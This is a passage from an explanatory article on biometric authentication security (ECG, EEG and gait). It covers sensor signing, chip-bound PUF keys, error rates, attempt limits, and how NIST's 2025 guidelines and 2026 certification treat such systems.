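A signature can show which sensor made a recording, but not what was touching the electrodes. A signing sensor would have produced valid signatures for the stolen heartbeats that researchers played into the Nymi band. A phone with such a sensor would also sign the walk of someone who had learned to imitate its owner. Karimian points out that no later cryptography can compensate for a sensor that accepts a fake.

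Signing could still make attacks on EEG considerably harder. Wang and colleagues gave their forgeries to the software as data, and so did Tapal and Bagley. If the headset signed its readings, an attacker would have to reproduce the right voltages at many electrodes at once, which neither team tried.

### Tying the signal to one chip

Karimian's survey, from August 2026, proposes a closer link between a person and a device. It uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. Some memory chips, for example, start up with a pattern of zeros and ones that differs from chip to chip. The proposed system works as follows:

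1. It converts a heartbeat or another biometric into a string of bits.
2. It uses that string to choose an input for the PUF, which produces an output specific to that chip.
3. It combines the two strings into a cryptographic key.
4. It uses the key to unlock a circuit that does not work correctly without it.

Data stolen from one device would not produce the right key on another. Malware couldn't gain access by changing "reject" to "accept", because the wrong heartbeat would produce the wrong key and the circuit would still malfunction. But a good enough forgery of the owner's heartbeat would produce the right key on the owner's device. An attacker might also read the key from the device after the owner has unlocked it.

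The design needs more consistent signals than ordinary matching does, because a cryptographic key has to be exactly right, while matching accepts signals that are similar. If each of a key's 128 bits had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole key would be correct only about 28% of the time. Error correction can fix this, but the extra data it needs may reveal something about the key. Keeping only the most stable features can make the key shorter or easier to guess.

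Requiring two steps also makes genuine logins fail more often. If the heartbeat step worked 95% of the time and the chip step 99%, a genuine login would work about 94% of the time. ECGs that drift over months would make the heartbeat step fail even more often.

### Two signals or two factors?

Suppose a forger can pass each of two checks half the time. If the two successes are independent, the forger will pass both 25% of the time. If the same victims are vulnerable to both, the figure could be as high as 50%.

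Two heart signals are probably closer to the second case, because an attacker can generate both from one stolen recording, as BioForge did with an ECG and body vibration. Krish and colleagues suggest combining clearly independent sources. A fingerprint and an ECG would be a better pair, since stealing one doesn't help to forge the other. But requiring both biometrics inconveniences genuine users, because two independent checks that each refuse 10% of genuine attempts will together refuse 19%.

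A device in the user's possession adds more protection than a second heart signal. A phone or security key can store a cryptographic secret and use it to answer a fresh challenge from the service. The heartbeat only unlocks the secret and never leaves the device, so a forged heartbeat is useless to someone who doesn't have the device. This makes large leaks of heart recordings much less dangerous, because few people who download them could also steal the owners' devices.

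That leaves thieves who have both the device and a usable recording, such as relatives or colleagues of the victim. A limit on tries can help against them. Under NIST's rules, a system can allow five failures in a row, or ten if it has a working check for fakes, before it must delay each further try by at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures, it must disable the biometric. If tries were independent, a forgery that works on 6.7% of them, the lowest rate implied by BioForge's success against most ECG systems, would get in 29% of the time within five tries and 97% of the time within 50. The delays would add only about 23 minutes, so a low limit is important.

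A biometric also can't make an account safer than the other login methods the account accepts. NIST requires services to offer a method that doesn't use biometrics, such as a PIN with the same device. This helps people whose heartbeat the sensor fails to recognize, but an attacker can also target the PIN instead of the heartbeat.

### What US guidelines allow

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in July 2025, cover logging in to US government systems over a network, but not physical access, such as opening doors. Other organisations can follow the guidelines voluntarily.

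Under the guidelines, a biometric may never stand alone. It has to accompany a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. The other main rules for biometrics are:

| Subject | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False matches with zero-effort impostors | At most one in 10,000, in every demographic group | Required |
| Genuine comparisons that fail | Under 5% | Recommended |
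| Impostor attacks accepted at the sensor | Under 7% | Recommended |
| Detection of fake faces | The system must include it | Required |
| Detection of fake fingerprints and irises | The system should include it | Recommended |
| Voice comparison | Not allowed | Prohibited |

The 7% limit is fairly loose. If a forgery worked 7% of the time and tries were independent, an attacker would have a 52% chance of getting in within the ten tries allowed before any delay. The physical device therefore has to provide much of the security.

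The guidelines ban voice comparison even when it is used alongside a device, but they do not ban gait, ECG or EEG. They list gait as an example of a biometric, and their definition is broad enough to include the other two. All three could therefore qualify in principle, but only as a second factor.

At NIST's false-match limit, the best published EEG system refused 20% of genuine attempts, four times the recommended maximum. Scagnetto's ECG system exceeded that maximum in two of three collections, even at a looser false-match limit. Published gait results don't show how many genuine users a system would refuse at NIST's limit.

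The attack success rates are also well above NIST's 7% limit. Nymi's matching software accepted about 26% of individual converted heartbeats in a small preliminary test, and phone-based gait systems accepted 26% of a trained imitator's samples. Neither test followed NIST's procedures.

Showing that a system meets the false-match limit would take much larger studies than most in this field. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent comparisons without a single false match in each demographic group. A study of 50 people has only 1,225 different pairs.

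The test impostors also have to be new to the system. Wang and colleagues found that the false acceptance rate (FAR) of an ordinary EEG classifier rose from 0.37% to 3.23% when its training data left out the people who later played the impostors, although this version was also trained on fewer people.

Two other NIST rules could require design changes. One requires a fixed threshold, which may rule out systems that set a different threshold for each user, such as BrainNet and the ECG schemes by Chiu and colleagues. The other requires users to present the biometric each time they authenticate, which for gait would mean walking a few steps for every login.

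### Certification in 2026

A standing White House rule gives federal agencies one year to adopt new NIST guidelines, according to the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against those guidelines. The deadline for the latest version passed in summer 2026. At about the same time, Kantara published criteria for assessing logins against that version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Services certified under the previous version can wait until their next assessment, which is due every three years, so some may not face the new checks until 2029.

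Biometric Update highlights the addition of injection attack detection. For logins, NIST's text on it requires a limit on attempts but only recommends checking that the sensor is genuine. The text sets no maximum acceptance rate for injected signals, and most researchers have delivered their forged heartbeats and brain signals by injection.
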